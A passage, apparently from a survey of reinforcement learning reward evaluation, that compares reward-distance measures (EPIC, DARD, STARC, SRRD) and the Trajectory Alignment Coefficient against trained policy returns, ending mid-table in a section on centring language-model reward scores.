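The estimates are in the right order, but the first is much too high. Skalse and colleagues suggest that noise can only increase the distance because the calculation adds up absolute values. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the estimate for the reversed reward is too low. Unrelated errors in the value networks for two rewards would explain both results. They would make matching canonical rewards look less alike and opposite ones look less opposed, moving every distance towards 1.41. The first and last estimates correspond to cosines of 0.60 and −0.46, instead of 1 and −1.

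VAL removes the potential only as accurately as its network has learned it, and an error that is small relative to a large potential can still be large relative to the reward. EPIC's sampling avoids this problem because shaping cancels exactly in every batch.

Skalse and colleagues do not consider the bias a fundamental problem if the aim is to rank several rewards by their distance from the true one. It is a problem when applying the regret bound, which requires the distance itself. An estimate of 0.90 for two equivalent rewards also makes it hard to recognise a learned reward that is nearly right.

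## How well the distances predict trained policies

An engineer usually can't use the regret bounds to predict how well a policy will perform, because the bounds are too loose or depend on constants that are too hard to find. Experiments can help. An experimenter computes how far several reward functions are from a known true reward, trains policies on them, and checks whether the nearer ones produce better policies.

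### EPIC in two mazes

Gleave and colleagues ran this test in PointMaze with the four learned rewards described earlier. They trained nine policies on each reward, for a million steps each, and scored them with the true reward. They then trained new policies in a second maze with the wall in a different place, where a policy from the first maze would run into it. All the distances in the table come from the first maze, under the coverage that mixes random and expert behaviour. The brackets give 95% intervals.

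| Reward | EPIC distance | Return, first maze | Return, second maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −5.2 (−6.0 to −4.5) | −6.6 (−7.1 to −5.8) |
| Regression | 0.026 | −5.5 (−6.3 to −4.7) | −6.3 (−6.8 to −5.6) |
| Preferences | 0.057 | −5.6 (−5.9 to −5.3) | −5.0 (−5.2 to −4.9) |
| AIRL, states only | 0.404 | −27.3 (−27.3 to −27.3) | −22.7 (−22.8 to −22.7) |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.894 | −30.7 (−31.7 to −29.9) | −29.0 (−29.8 to −28.0) |

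In both mazes, the two rewards close to the true reward produced policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, and the two distant rewards produced very bad policies. The distances therefore helped predict policy quality even in a maze that was not used to compute them. But the test included only four rewards, and a random ranking would put the two good ones first one time in six.

The distances do not predict which of the two good rewards is better. The preference reward is about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward, yet its policies did equally well in the first maze and clearly better in the second. In the second maze they also did better than policies trained on the true reward, probably because training on the true reward stopped short of the best policy. Differences of one or two points in return may therefore reflect how easy a reward is to learn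 from, which a distance unaffected by shaping cannot predict.

EPIC was most useful for the AIRL rewards. In the first maze, the policies AIRL trained alongside these rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1, about the same as policies trained on the true reward. An engineer who judged the rewards by those policies would have accepted both. But new policies trained on the same rewards failed, as the EPIC distances suggested they would.

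Gleave and colleagues also saved each reward at several points during its training and compared its distance with the regret of a policy trained on it. The two followed each other closely, but the paper gives no correlation coefficient. Both tend to fall as a reward learner improves, so any sensible measure of error would show some agreement.

Two rival measures also ranked the four learned rewards in the same order as their first-maze returns. Episode return correlation (ERC) did so under random, expert and mixed coverage, and NPEC, which searches for the nearest equivalent reward, did so under random and mixed coverage. PointMaze therefore gives little evidence that EPIC's canonical form improves predictions. In a rerun in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, the regression reward had a plain Pearson distance of 0.007 from the true reward under random coverage, even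 lower than its EPIC distance of 0.015. This reward contained almost no shaping for EPIC to remove, which may explain why EPIC showed no clear advantage.

The reward learners also had unusually good data. Regression used ten million time steps of labels and preference learning used five million, all computed from the true reward. Gleave and colleagues took these transitions from the same kinds of rollouts they used to measure the distances. AIRL came last even though they trained it with five random seeds and kept the result with the highest true return.

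### EPIC against DARD

Wulfe and colleagues gave EPIC a harder test in two other tasks, Bouncing Balls and Reacher, the simulated robot arm. In Bouncing Balls, the agent steers to a goal while avoiding randomly moving balls, and the agent and the goal jump to new positions after each success. They fitted the learned rewards to a shaped version of the true reward, so a good measure had to remove the shaping. They repeated the procedure, from collecting data to training policies, with five random seeds.

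Wulfe and colleagues used one of the learned rewards to check why EPIC fails. They trained it by regression on shuffled data, in which each state appears with an action and a next state drawn at random from the dataset. EPIC evaluates rewards on these same transitions, most of which are impossible. The table gives distances from the true reward under random coverage, and returns with their standard errors.

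| Task | Reward | DARD | EPIC | Plain Pearson | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls | True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.6 ± 0.4 |
| | Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.642 | 12.0 ± 0.2 |
| | Shaped, noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 0.642 | 12.2 ± 0.1 |
| | Regression, shuffled data | 0.012 | 0.014 | 0.642 | 11.9 ± 0.1 |
| | Regression | 0.028 | 0.690 | 0.642 | 12.0 ± 0.1 |
| | Preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 0.668 | 10.8 ± 0.1 |
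| Reacher | True reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 ± 1.1 |
| | Shaped | 0 | 0 | 0.369 | 78.4 ± 3.2 |
| | Shaped, noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.529 | 0.368 | 83.4 ± 0.7 |
| | Regression, shuffled data | 0.031 | 0.027 | 0.370 | 80.4 ± 0.9 |
| | Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 0.371 | 82.3 ± 1.3 |
| | Preferences | 0.064 | 0.165 | 0.370 | 32.8 ± 5.0 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression reward trained policies as good as any, but its EPIC distance from the true reward was 0.690, almost as large as an unrelated reward's would be. Its DARD distance was 0.028. The reward trained on shuffled data led to equally good policies and had an EPIC distance of only 0.014, which shows that impossible transitions caused the regression reward's large EPIC distance.

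For the reward with noise on impossible moves, the average that EPIC subtracts at each state is mostly noise and close to zero. EPIC therefore removes hardly any of the shaping, and the distance is 0.642, the same as without canonicalisation.

Wulfe and colleagues made this failure more likely by choosing inputs for the reward network that would be misleading on impossible transitions. One input was the squared change in the positions of the other balls. The balls barely move in a real step, so this number is normally tiny, but it can be very large between two randomly chosen states, which gives the network inputs unlike any in its training data. EPIC might have performed better on a network with other inputs.

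Reacher had no such inputs, because the network received only the state, action and next state. EPIC still placed the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward had a return of 33, compared with 82 for the regression reward. The difference in EPIC distance, 0.017, is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it is weak evidence that EPIC ranks the two wrongly. There is stronger support for the finding that EPIC could not distinguish the two rewards despite the large gap in returns. DARD ranked them correctly, with a difference of almost five standard errors under random coverage and more than three under expert coverage.

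The plain Pearson distance did no better than EPIC in Reacher, giving 0.371 for the regression reward and 0.370 for the preference reward. In these tasks, unlike in PointMaze, a useful measure had to remove shaping. It also had to avoid using rewards for impossible transitions. DARD did both, and its results under random coverage hardly changed when Wulfe and colleagues replaced the transition model with one learned from data.

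These tasks favoured DARD, since Wulfe and colleagues had adapted Reacher to suit it. In PointMaze, which they did not design, DARD did poorly, and expert coverage did not help. The regression reward's DARD distance there rose to 0.480, compared with an EPIC distance of 0.034.

In Bouncing Balls, the true reward and its shaped version are at distance 0 under both EPIC and DARD, but policies trained on the shaped version earned 12.0, compared with 9.6 for policies trained on the true reward. This gap is twice as large as the gap in returns between the regression and preference rewards. Shaping can help a learning algorithm find a good policy in the time available. None of these distances can predict this benefit, because they ignore shaping.

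### Rewards with random weights

Learned rewards tend to be fairly close to the true reward, so Wulfe and colleagues also tested DARD on a wider range of rewards. They generated 128 rewards for Reacher by randomly weighting its three components: the penalty for distance from the target, the penalty for large actions, and the bonus for reaching the target. The penalties had weights between 0 and 1, and the bonus between −1 and 1. They trained a policy on each reward.

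Rewards with a small DARD distance generally produced policies with a high true return. However, much of this pattern depends on the sign of the bonus. If the bonus is negative, the agent learns to avoid the target, and its true return falls sharply. About half of the random rewards have a negative bonus, so a measure that detected only this sign would also appear to predict returns. The paper shows scatter plots but no correlation coefficients, and it does not report EPIC distances for the same rewards.

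The exceptions include some rewards that were close to the true one but produced poor policies. Most of these had a large bonus for reaching the target and only a small penalty for distance from it, so the agent received little guidance until it reached the target by chance. In Wulfe and colleagues' experience, longer training eventually gives good policies for such rewards. This is the same false negative that makes the rollout method unreliable, and the distance may be a better measure of these rewards than the trained policies are.

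Other rewards had large distances but produced good policies. They had almost no penalty for large actions, and the agent used violent movements to reach the target quickly. It incurred a heavy penalty under the true reward for a few steps, then stayed still and collected the bonus. Large actions are common under random coverage, so differences in the penalty for them made up much of the distance, even though the trained policy took them only briefly. Wulfe and colleagues did not find these exceptions under expert coverage, where most actions are small.

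### Reward pairs in random environments

Skalse and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in which they could compute good and bad policies without a learning algorithm. They generated 192 environments, each with 32 states and four actions. On average, an action could lead to about five of the states, and transitions to the rest were practically impossible.

For each environment, Skalse and colleagues drew 16 pairs of random rewards, making some of the rewards sparse and rescaling, shifting or shaping others. They then moved from the first reward of each pair to the second in 16 equal steps and compared the first reward with the result of every step. Across the 192 environments, this gave 192 × 16 × 16 = 49,152 comparisons. They included the intermediate steps because two random rewards with this many entries are almost always nearly unrelated, so comparing only such pairs would always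 have given large distances.

They used value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, to find the best and worst policies for each reward. They then estimated returns by simulating one episode from every starting state. They measured regret as the return lost by using the other reward's optimal policy, divided by the difference between the best and worst returns, and averaged this over both directions.

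The experiment covered 223 measures, including the regret itself. The others combined six ways of canonicalising a reward (including leaving it unchanged) with different norms for rescaling the result and for measuring the distance. The table gives their correlations with regret. VAL is the canonical form that subtracts the value of a fixed policy and averages over next states. The last two columns give the highest and lowest correlations across all choices of norms that included rescaling.

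| Canonical form | L2 for both steps | L1 for both steps | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 | −0.048 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 | 0.052 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.095 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 | −0.044 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 | 0.707 |

When both steps use L2, as in the original EPIC and DARD distances, STARC predicts regret best. VAL, STARC's canonical form, beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms. In one of the two exceptions, neither form worked well, because the measure skipped rescaling.

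If distance and regret were jointly normal with these correlations, an engineer who chose the reward with the smaller distance from a pair would get the one with less regret about 71% of the time without canonicalisation, 78% with EPIC, 83% with STARC using L2 and 84% with STARC using L1. The real distribution is unlikely to be normal, so these figures are only a guide. Moving from no canonicalisation to EPIC makes a larger difference than moving from EPIC to STARC.

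The choice of norm matters about as much as the canonical form. Some norms weight each transition by its probability, so impossible transitions have no effect. With a weighted L1 norm for both rescaling and distance, EPIC's canonical form reaches 0.830, which closes two thirds of its gap to STARC with L2. DARD's canonical form reaches 0.861 with L1 for rescaling and weighted L1 for distance, slightly above STARC with L2.

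The highest correlation with this kind of regret, 0.876, came from a measure outside the STARC family, so being sound and complete did not guarantee the best result. This measure uses VAL without averaging over next states, so it removes shaping but not next-state redistribution. Skalse and colleagues suggest that the weighted norm has a similar effect to removing redistribution, because it gives little weight to rare transitions and none to impossible ones.

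A poor combination of norms can make a distance almost useless as a predictor. The correlation for EPIC's canonical form falls to 0.052 when rewards are rescaled by the weighted L∞ norm and compared with the unweighted L∞ norm. The weighted norm takes the largest reward after weighting by probability, so impossible transitions do not affect it. The unweighted norm takes the largest difference on any transition, which is often an impossible one. VAL gives an action the same value whichever state follows, so impossible transitions cannot stand out, and its correlation under the same norms is 0.816.

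STARC's lower sensitivity to the choice of norms may matter more to an engineer than its higher peak correlation, because without a true reward the engineer can't find out which norms work best. Skalse and colleagues identified the best norms using the same comparisons for which they report the correlations. They describe their evidence about which STARC distance to use as "indicative, but not conclusive".

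The results also depend on how the environments and rewards were generated. About 84% of all transitions are practically impossible, but the experiment gives EPIC and DARD uniform coverage of all transitions. This puts both at a disadvantage and removes much of DARD's advantage over EPIC, since DARD normally compares rewards on transitions from real rollouts. However, moving between two rewards in equal steps changes the values for possible and impossible transitions at the same rate, so disagreement on impossible transitions is a reasonable guide to disagreement on possible ones. This isn't guaranteed for a learned reward, which may be why EPIC failed so much more severely in Bouncing Balls than here.

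This experiment calculates regret using only optimal policies, whereas the STARC theorems concern the worst pair of policies that the learned reward allows. It also leaves out the difficulties of training. The correlations therefore show how well a distance predicts the result of perfect optimisation in a small known environment. Skalse and colleagues trained no policies in their continuous Reacher experiment, so it adds no evidence about returns.

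Nyanhongo and colleagues call STARC's improvement over EPIC and DARD marginal and object to the amount of computation it requires. Finding the value of a fixed policy requires repeated passes over the states, which they argue can take about as much computation as finding a good policy by value iteration. The objection is strongest in small environments, where planning is easy.

### What the SRRD experiments measure

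There is less evidence on how well SRRD, the distance for rewards known only on recorded transitions, predicts the performance of trained policies. Neither of Nyanhongo and colleagues' two main experiments trains policies on the rewards and compares the policies' returns.

Their first experiment tests whether each distance comes out at 0, the correct value, for two shaped versions of the same reward when data are missing. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified version of Bouncing Balls, and added shaping terms between one and five times as large as the rewards. They drew separate samples of the two rewards from between 1 and 2,000 rollouts and averaged the distances over 200 trials. SRRD approached 0 with fewer transitions than DARD or EPIC. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, the samples always covered less than 10% of all transitions, and EPIC did little better than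 a plain Pearson distance. A useful distance must pass this test, but a measure that gave 0 for every pair of rewards would also pass.

The second experiment tests whether rewards from the same agent are closer together than those from different agents. Nyanhongo and colleagues collected behaviour from several agents in each of seven settings, including the strategy game StarCraft II, robot manipulation and hospital records. They inferred rewards from each agent's behaviour with three inverse reinforcement learning methods, and also used hand-written rewards or game scores. A classifier then predicted which agent a reward came from, based on the nearest rewards whose agents were known.

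SRRD gave significantly more accurate guesses than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of setting and reward type, and than DARD in 24. Most of the gains were small. The median improvement over EPIC was just above two percentage points, though in one case, a simulated battle between drones, accuracy rose from 63.7% to 78.3%. SRRD's advantage was clearest on the hand-written rewards and game scores, and Nyanhongo and colleagues attribute this to the shaping they had added to some of them.

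This experiment shows that the distances capture something about behaviour, but it learns rewards from behaviour, whereas an engineer wants to know what behaviour a reward will produce. Two rewards learned from the same agent may be close because the learning method makes the same mistakes both times. This would count as a success for the classifier even if both rewards trained bad policies.

### The same distance in different tasks

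The experiments provide better support for using a distance to rank rewards within one task than for interpreting its value. The table lists learned rewards from experiments by Gleave et al. and Wulfe et al. in order of EPIC distance, with all distances computed under random coverage.

| EPIC distance | Task and reward | Return | Return when trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | PointMaze, regression (Wulfe and colleagues) | −8.0 | −4.7 |
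| 0.036 | PointMaze, regression (Gleave and colleagues) | −5.5 | −5.2 |
| 0.069 | PointMaze, preferences | −5.6 | −5.2 |
| 0.165 | Reacher, preferences | 32.8 | 82.4 |
| 0.182 | Reacher, regression | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| 0.572 | PointMaze, AIRL, states only | −27.3 | −5.2 |
| 0.690 | Bouncing Balls, regression | 12.0 | 9.6 |
| 0.697 | Bouncing Balls, preferences | 10.8 | 9.6 |
| 0.776 | PointMaze, AIRL, states and actions | −30.7 | −5.2 |

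No distance threshold separates the good rewards from the bad ones. Policies trained on a reward at 0.690 were excellent, while those trained on one at 0.165 lost more than half the return. Even within PointMaze, policies trained on the reward with the smallest distance lost 3.3 points of return, while those trained on a similar reward at more than twice the distance lost only 0.3. Wulfe and colleagues say they could not exactly reproduce the original returns for learned rewards, so some of this difference may come from policy training.

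DARD distances have the same problem. In Bouncing Balls, the preference reward had a distance of 0.110, and its policies earned 10% less than those of the regression reward. In Reacher, its distance was smaller, at 0.064, but its policies earned 60% less. The coverage distribution also changes the scale. In Reacher, the good regression reward had a distance of 0.050 under random coverage and 0.184 under expert coverage. The expert-coverage figure is larger than the bad preference reward's distance under random coverage. Distances can be meaningfully compared only if they were computed in the same environment with the same coverage.

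To interpret a single distance, an engineer could compute the distances of a few other rewards in the same task, such as a random reward, a reversed one, and versions of the true reward with known mistakes. This would show which values are large for that task and coverage distribution. To learn how much a given mistake lowers the return, the engineer would also need to train policies on some of these rewards.

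The two papers trained policies on only twelve learned rewards in total, counting the version of PointMaze with longer time steps as a separate task. The tasks were all small simulations, and the team that proposed each distance also chose or adapted the main tasks for testing it. EPIC did well in PointMaze and badly in Wulfe and colleagues' tasks, while DARD did the reverse. All twelve rewards were learned from synthetic data, either labels computed from the true reward or demonstrations by a policy trained on it. Human labels are scarcer and contain systematic mistakes, so rewards learned from people may have different kinds of errors.

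## Comparing how rewards rank whole trajectories

EPIC, DARD and STARC compare the values of a learned reward with those of another reward function. Someone still designing a reward has no such function to compare with, but can usually watch two attempts at a task and tell which went better. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) introduces the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), a score that compares a person's ranking of trajectories with the order of their returns under a reward function.

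### From a ranking to a score

TAC requires a reward function, a discount, and a person's judgements of which trajectory in each pair is better, or whether they are equally good. The judgements must not contradict one another, but they need not cover every pair. Let P be the number of pairs that the person and the reward function put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders. Let X be the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y the number tied only in the person's judgement. Then

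TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

This is Kendall's tau-b, a standard rank correlation that runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Muslimani and colleagues give an example with three car journeys and a gamble between two of them. The gamble's expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4.

| Item | Return | Rank by return | Person's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip | 10 | 1 | 1 |
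| 90% safe trip, 10% crash | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Staying parked | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Crash | −50 | 4 | 4 |

The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on whether the gamble is better than staying parked, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Without ties, TAC equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. In work on language models, p is called pairwise accuracy.

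The same formula can compare two reward functions if the second function's ranking replaces the person's. Without ties, (1 − TAC)/2 is the share of pairs that the two functions order differently. This share obeys the triangle inequality, because if R₁ and R₃ order a pair differently, R₂ must order it differently from one of them.

If only the three single journeys were ranked, TAC would be 1 for any negative crash return, even −0.01. Adding the gamble limits the magnitude, because TAC is then 1 only if the crash return is below −90, which makes the gamble worse than staying parked. TAC is still 1 for both −91 and −1,000,000. Gambles with a lower chance of crashing would distinguish these values, but the studies described below rank only single trajectories.

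### Changes that preserve the ranking

If trajectories never end, multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant changes every return in the same way and leaves TAC unchanged. Potential shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from each return, so it also preserves the ranking if the trajectories or gambles in each pair have the same distribution of starting states.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Suppose two trajectories start in different states and have returns of 10 and 4. Shaping with a potential of 7 in the first starting state and 0 in the second changes the returns to 3 and 4, which reverses their order. Episode return correlation (ERC) has the same weakness, whereas EPIC removes shaping regardless of where trajectories start.

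Because real trajectories end, shaping can affect how they rank. With γ = 0.99 and 200-step episodes, it still adds about 13% of the final state's potential to the return, which can change a close comparison. Adding a constant to every step's reward can also reorder episodes of different lengths. This can change the best policy too, as in the maze example, so TAC's sensitivity to it is appropriate.

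Next-state redistribution can change TAC even when it doesn't change any policy's expected return, because a single trajectory contains only one of the possible next states. On the slippery grid, the two rewards rank all policies the same way but rank some individual trajectories differently. Ranking policies by expected return would avoid this, but people find it easier to judge one video clip than a distribution of outcomes.

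### Which trajectories to rank

A ranking gives no information about behaviour it leaves out, so Muslimani and colleagues recommend including trajectories that show different kinds of behaviour. In their grid task, they used partly trained agents to get four trajectories from each of the low, medium and high ranges of performance.

A test of whether 12 trajectories are enough compared how 54 reward functions ranked when scored on small samples and when scored on a set of 1,200 trajectories.

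| Trajectories in sample | Average rank correlation with the scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.795 |
| 12 | 0.828 |
| 25 | 0.930 |
| 100 | 0.979 |
| 500 | 0.992 |

A correlation of 0.828 means that the small sample puts about 91% of pairs of reward functions in the same order as the large one, ignoring ties. This is good for 12 trajectories, but the test measures only sampling error. If a kind of behaviour is missing from all 1,200 trajectories, the correlation will not reveal it.

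### Two studies with reward designers

Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, a four-by-four grid with food and water in the corners. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while thirsty. Participants received a ranking of 12 trajectories, supposedly from an expert, and tried to choose the reward that matched it. A choice counted as correct if the chosen reward trained better policies than the alternative.

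| Information shown | Correct choices | Reported workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Reward functions and TAC | 93% | 1.96 |
| Reward functions, TAC and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Participants chose between very different rewards. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than two steps without hunger, while those trained on the better one averaged between 30 and 52. The "expert" ranking came from the same measure that scored the policies, so it contained no human mistakes. The study therefore shows that TAC helps people reject a useless reward when the ranking is reliable, but not whether it can tell two fairly good ones apart.

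In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of those pairs. Everyone could see the return of each clip under their current weights, and six of the 11 also saw TAC.

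Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group with TAC and 20% of the time in the group without it. The difference was statistically significant, but the groups were very small. The group without TAC had five people and a standard error of 20 percentage points, which is possible only if one person's reward succeeded almost every time and the other four almost never did. Participants with TAC reported a 30% lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for those without it.

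To avoid this manual work, Muslimani and colleagues trained rewards to maximise Soft-TAC, a smooth version of TAC. Ordinary TAC counts each untied pair as +1 or −1. Soft-TAC instead uses tanh(αΔ), where Δ is the return of the preferred trajectory minus that of the other, and α controls how steeply the function rises from −1 to 1. A badly misjudged pair therefore has little influence on training, whereas training with the usual cross-entropy loss keeps adjusting the reward to correct it.

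The choice between the Soft-TAC and cross-entropy losses made a difference in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the weight for progress along the track was learned from 1,429 comparisons of lap times. Soft-TAC gave a weight of 7.0, and the resulting policies had an average lap time of 270.7 seconds. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 and an average lap time of 277.7 seconds. In Lunar Lander and Hopper, the differences between the two losses were not statistically significant. Hopper policies trained on Soft-TAC rewards had a return of about 1,011, compared with 2,540 for policies trained on the true reward.

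### Does TAC agree with policy returns?

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) reports both TAC and policy returns for five reward learning methods. The paper's own method, R4, learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". It takes one trajectory from each rating class, ranks them by predicted return, and adjusts the learned reward until the ranks match the ratings. RbRL also uses ratings, while PEBBLE, SURF and QPA use preferences. For this comparison, Kharyal and colleagues generated all the feedback from the true reward.

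| Method | Walker: TAC | Walker: return | Cheetah: TAC | Cheetah: return | Humanoid: TAC | Humanoid: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R4 | 0.72 | 737 | 0.60 | 748 | 0.63 | 537 |
| QPA | 0.65 | 627 | 0.81 | 502 | 0.15 | 6 |
| SURF | 0.54 | 367 | 0.84 | 496 | 0.16 | 5 |
| PEBBLE | 0.47 | 246 | 0.88 | 464 | 0.35 | 30 |
| RbRL | 0.26 | 77 | 0.02 | 111 | −0.01 | 5 |

In the walker task, TAC and return rank the five methods identically. In the humanoid task, they agree on the best two methods, and the other three fail. In the cheetah task, they rank the top four in opposite orders. The returns of QPA, SURF and PEBBLE are too close and variable for their order to mean much, but R4 has by far the best return and only the fourth-highest TAC.

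Across the three tasks, TAC and return ranked 22 of the 30 pairs of methods the same way. TAC was better at identifying failures than at choosing the best method. Every reward with a TAC below 0.3 produced a poor policy, but some rewards with a TAC above 0.8 produced much worse policies than one with a TAC of 0.60.

Differences in the trajectories may explain part of the disagreement. Kharyal and colleagues calculated TAC on trajectories encountered during training, which vary with the training method. A successful agent may produce many good trajectories with similar returns, which are harder to rank than a mixture of successes and failures. The returns also come from policies trained while the reward was changing, so they don't measure how well a new policy would learn from the final reward.

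*Specifying Reward Functions for RL without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) uses TAC instead of policy performance. Its method, EARS, uses language models to propose features for a reward, then learns the weights from preferences between imagined trajectories. The paper tests EARS on simulations of pandemic rules, insulin treatment and motorway traffic, with two true rewards for each.

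They give two reasons for choosing TAC. First, training policies in these simulations takes a lot of computation, and finding an optimal one is intractable. Second, TAC checks how a reward ranks all the test trajectories, while a policy's performance shows only what happened when an agent pursued the highest-ranked behaviour it could find.

With 2,000 simulated noisy preferences, EARS reached TAC scores of 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards, and 0.74 and 0.71 for the two insulin rewards. These scores may be too high because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues calculated TAC on the same 500 trajectories to which they had fitted a stand-in for the true reward. They used this stand-in to simulate preferences between imagined trajectories.

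A second test avoids this problem by having a language model judge the imagined trajectories from a detailed description of the true reward. For the first insulin reward, EARS scored 0.84, while a language model that wrote the reward directly from the same description scored 0.21. For the first traffic reward, EARS scored 0.20 and the direct method scored 0.17. The researchers did not train policies on any of these rewards, so their results don't show whether a higher TAC leads to a higher return.

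The 500 test trajectories came from policies at various stages of training on the true reward. Such policies may never behave in the ways a flawed reward encourages. In the traffic experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, a policy trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps. If no test trajectory contains a blocked ramp, TAC can't show that a learned reward favours blocking ramps.

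### A high score with the worst outcome

TAC has no regret bound like those for EPIC and the STARC distances, and a high score offers little protection against a bad policy. Suppose one of 500 trajectories in the insulin task ends in the patient's death, and a learned reward ranks it first instead of last but orders all the others correctly. Only 499 of the 124,750 pairs are wrong, so TAC is 0.992, but an agent that maximises the learned reward will choose the fatal trajectory if it can.

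With n trajectories, moving the worst one to the top gives a TAC of 1 − 4/n, so with enough trajectories TAC can be arbitrarily close to 1 while the regret is as large as possible. Conversely, reversing the order of the worst 250 trajectories lowers TAC to 0.50 without affecting an agent that can reach the best one. Errors like this could also help explain R4's result in the cheetah task.

Discarding magnitudes is an advantage when some trajectories are fatal. One of the true insulin rewards gives −10¹³ for a death, so fatal trajectories almost entirely determine the Pearson correlation between returns. TAC weights every pair of trajectories equally, so it can still show whether a reward ranks good treatment above mediocre treatment among the survivors. A designer who cares about both deaths and treatment quality could report TAC for the survivors and separately check that every fatal trajectory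 ranks below every nonfatal one.

### From the best action to the full reward

How much of the ranking of trajectories a learned reward must get right depends on what the reward is for. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* compares several standards for this in a setting where an observer watches someone who is still learning what to do and, after every step, estimates that person's reward.

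The weakest measure, the best-response distance, is the regret from taking the action that looks best under the estimate. The strongest measures are norms, including the largest difference for any action. The KL divergence between the choices of two Boltzmann-rational agents, one using the estimated reward and the other the true one, falls between these in strength. The paper sums each measure over all the steps.

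The table shows a single step for the user whose true rewards for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1. The KL divergence uses β = 1, and TAC treats each action as a one-step trajectory.

| Learned rewards for A, B, C | Best-response distance | TAC | KL divergence | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 6, 4, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.12 | 3 |
| 103, 102, 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 100 |
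| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | −1 | 1.15 | 2 |

The first row is the learned order A, C, B from the earlier example, and it passes only the best-response test. A TAC of 1 requires the whole order to be right, and a KL divergence of 0 also requires the right gaps between rewards. In the third row, the largest difference is 100, even though adding 100 to every reward is harmless. The paper avoids this problem by requiring the true and estimated rewards to have the same sum.

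The standard an observer can meet depends on how the person learns. If we know only that the person's average loss per step shrinks towards zero, the observer can keep the best-response distance low by assuming that the person's latest action is the best one, but no method can guarantee a low total for the KL divergence or the norms. Someone who always chooses A may strongly prefer it or may be indifferent between all three actions, and the observer can't tell which from the choices alone.

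If the person instead becomes Boltzmann-rational, they occasionally choose B or C, and these choices are informative, as mistakes are in noisy comparisons. The paper proves that the observer's average error, measured by the largest difference, can then shrink towards zero.

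## Judging the reward models of language models

A reward model gives one score, r(x,y), to a language model's whole answer y to a prompt x. As in the earlier RLHF examples, the prompt is the state and the answer is the action. The episode ends after one step, and the potential of the final state must be zero, so shaping adds only −Φ(x). Shaping therefore changes r(x,y) to r(x,y) + b(x), where the offset b(x) can be any function of the prompt.

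The offset does not change which policy is best, because the user chooses the prompt and the policy chooses only the answer. This is still true under a KL penalty, because the offset multiplies the factor exp(βr) for every answer to a prompt by the same amount, exp(βb(x)), which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that one could therefore change the mean reward of any prompt without changing the optimal policy, so a low mean does not show that a prompt is hard.

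Scores must be scaled by the same factor for every prompt to preserve the ranking of policies. Multiplying the scores for a single prompt by 10 keeps its answers in the same order, but gives that prompt more weight when one policy does better on it and another does better elsewhere. Two reward models therefore rank all policies alike only if one equals a·r(x,y) + b(x), where r is the other model and a is a positive constant. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) also uses this form of equivalence.

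Most reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt using the Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the loss unchanged. Two networks that fit the same preferences equally well can thus have very different offsets for the same prompt.

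### Centring the scores

An engineer can remove the offset by subtracting each prompt's mean score:

c(r)(x,y) = r(x,y) − E[r(x,Y)], where Y is an answer from the initial language model

This is VAL, the STARC canonical form, with the initial language model as the fixed policy. In a one-step episode, the value of a prompt under that policy is the mean score of its answers. EPIC's formula would draw answers independently of the prompt, so it would need scores for mismatched pairs, such as a question about tax answered with a soup recipe. Those scores may be as unreliable as a learned reward for an impossible move.

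After centring, the Pearson distance between two reward models does not depend on their offsets or scales. Suppose two prompts have three possible answers each, and the initial language model writes each prompt's three answers equally often.

| | True reward | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, answer 1 | 9 | 11 | 1 |
| Prompt 1, answer 2 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Prompt 1, answer 3 | 11 | 9 | 3 |
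| Prompt 2, answer 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Prompt 2, answer 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
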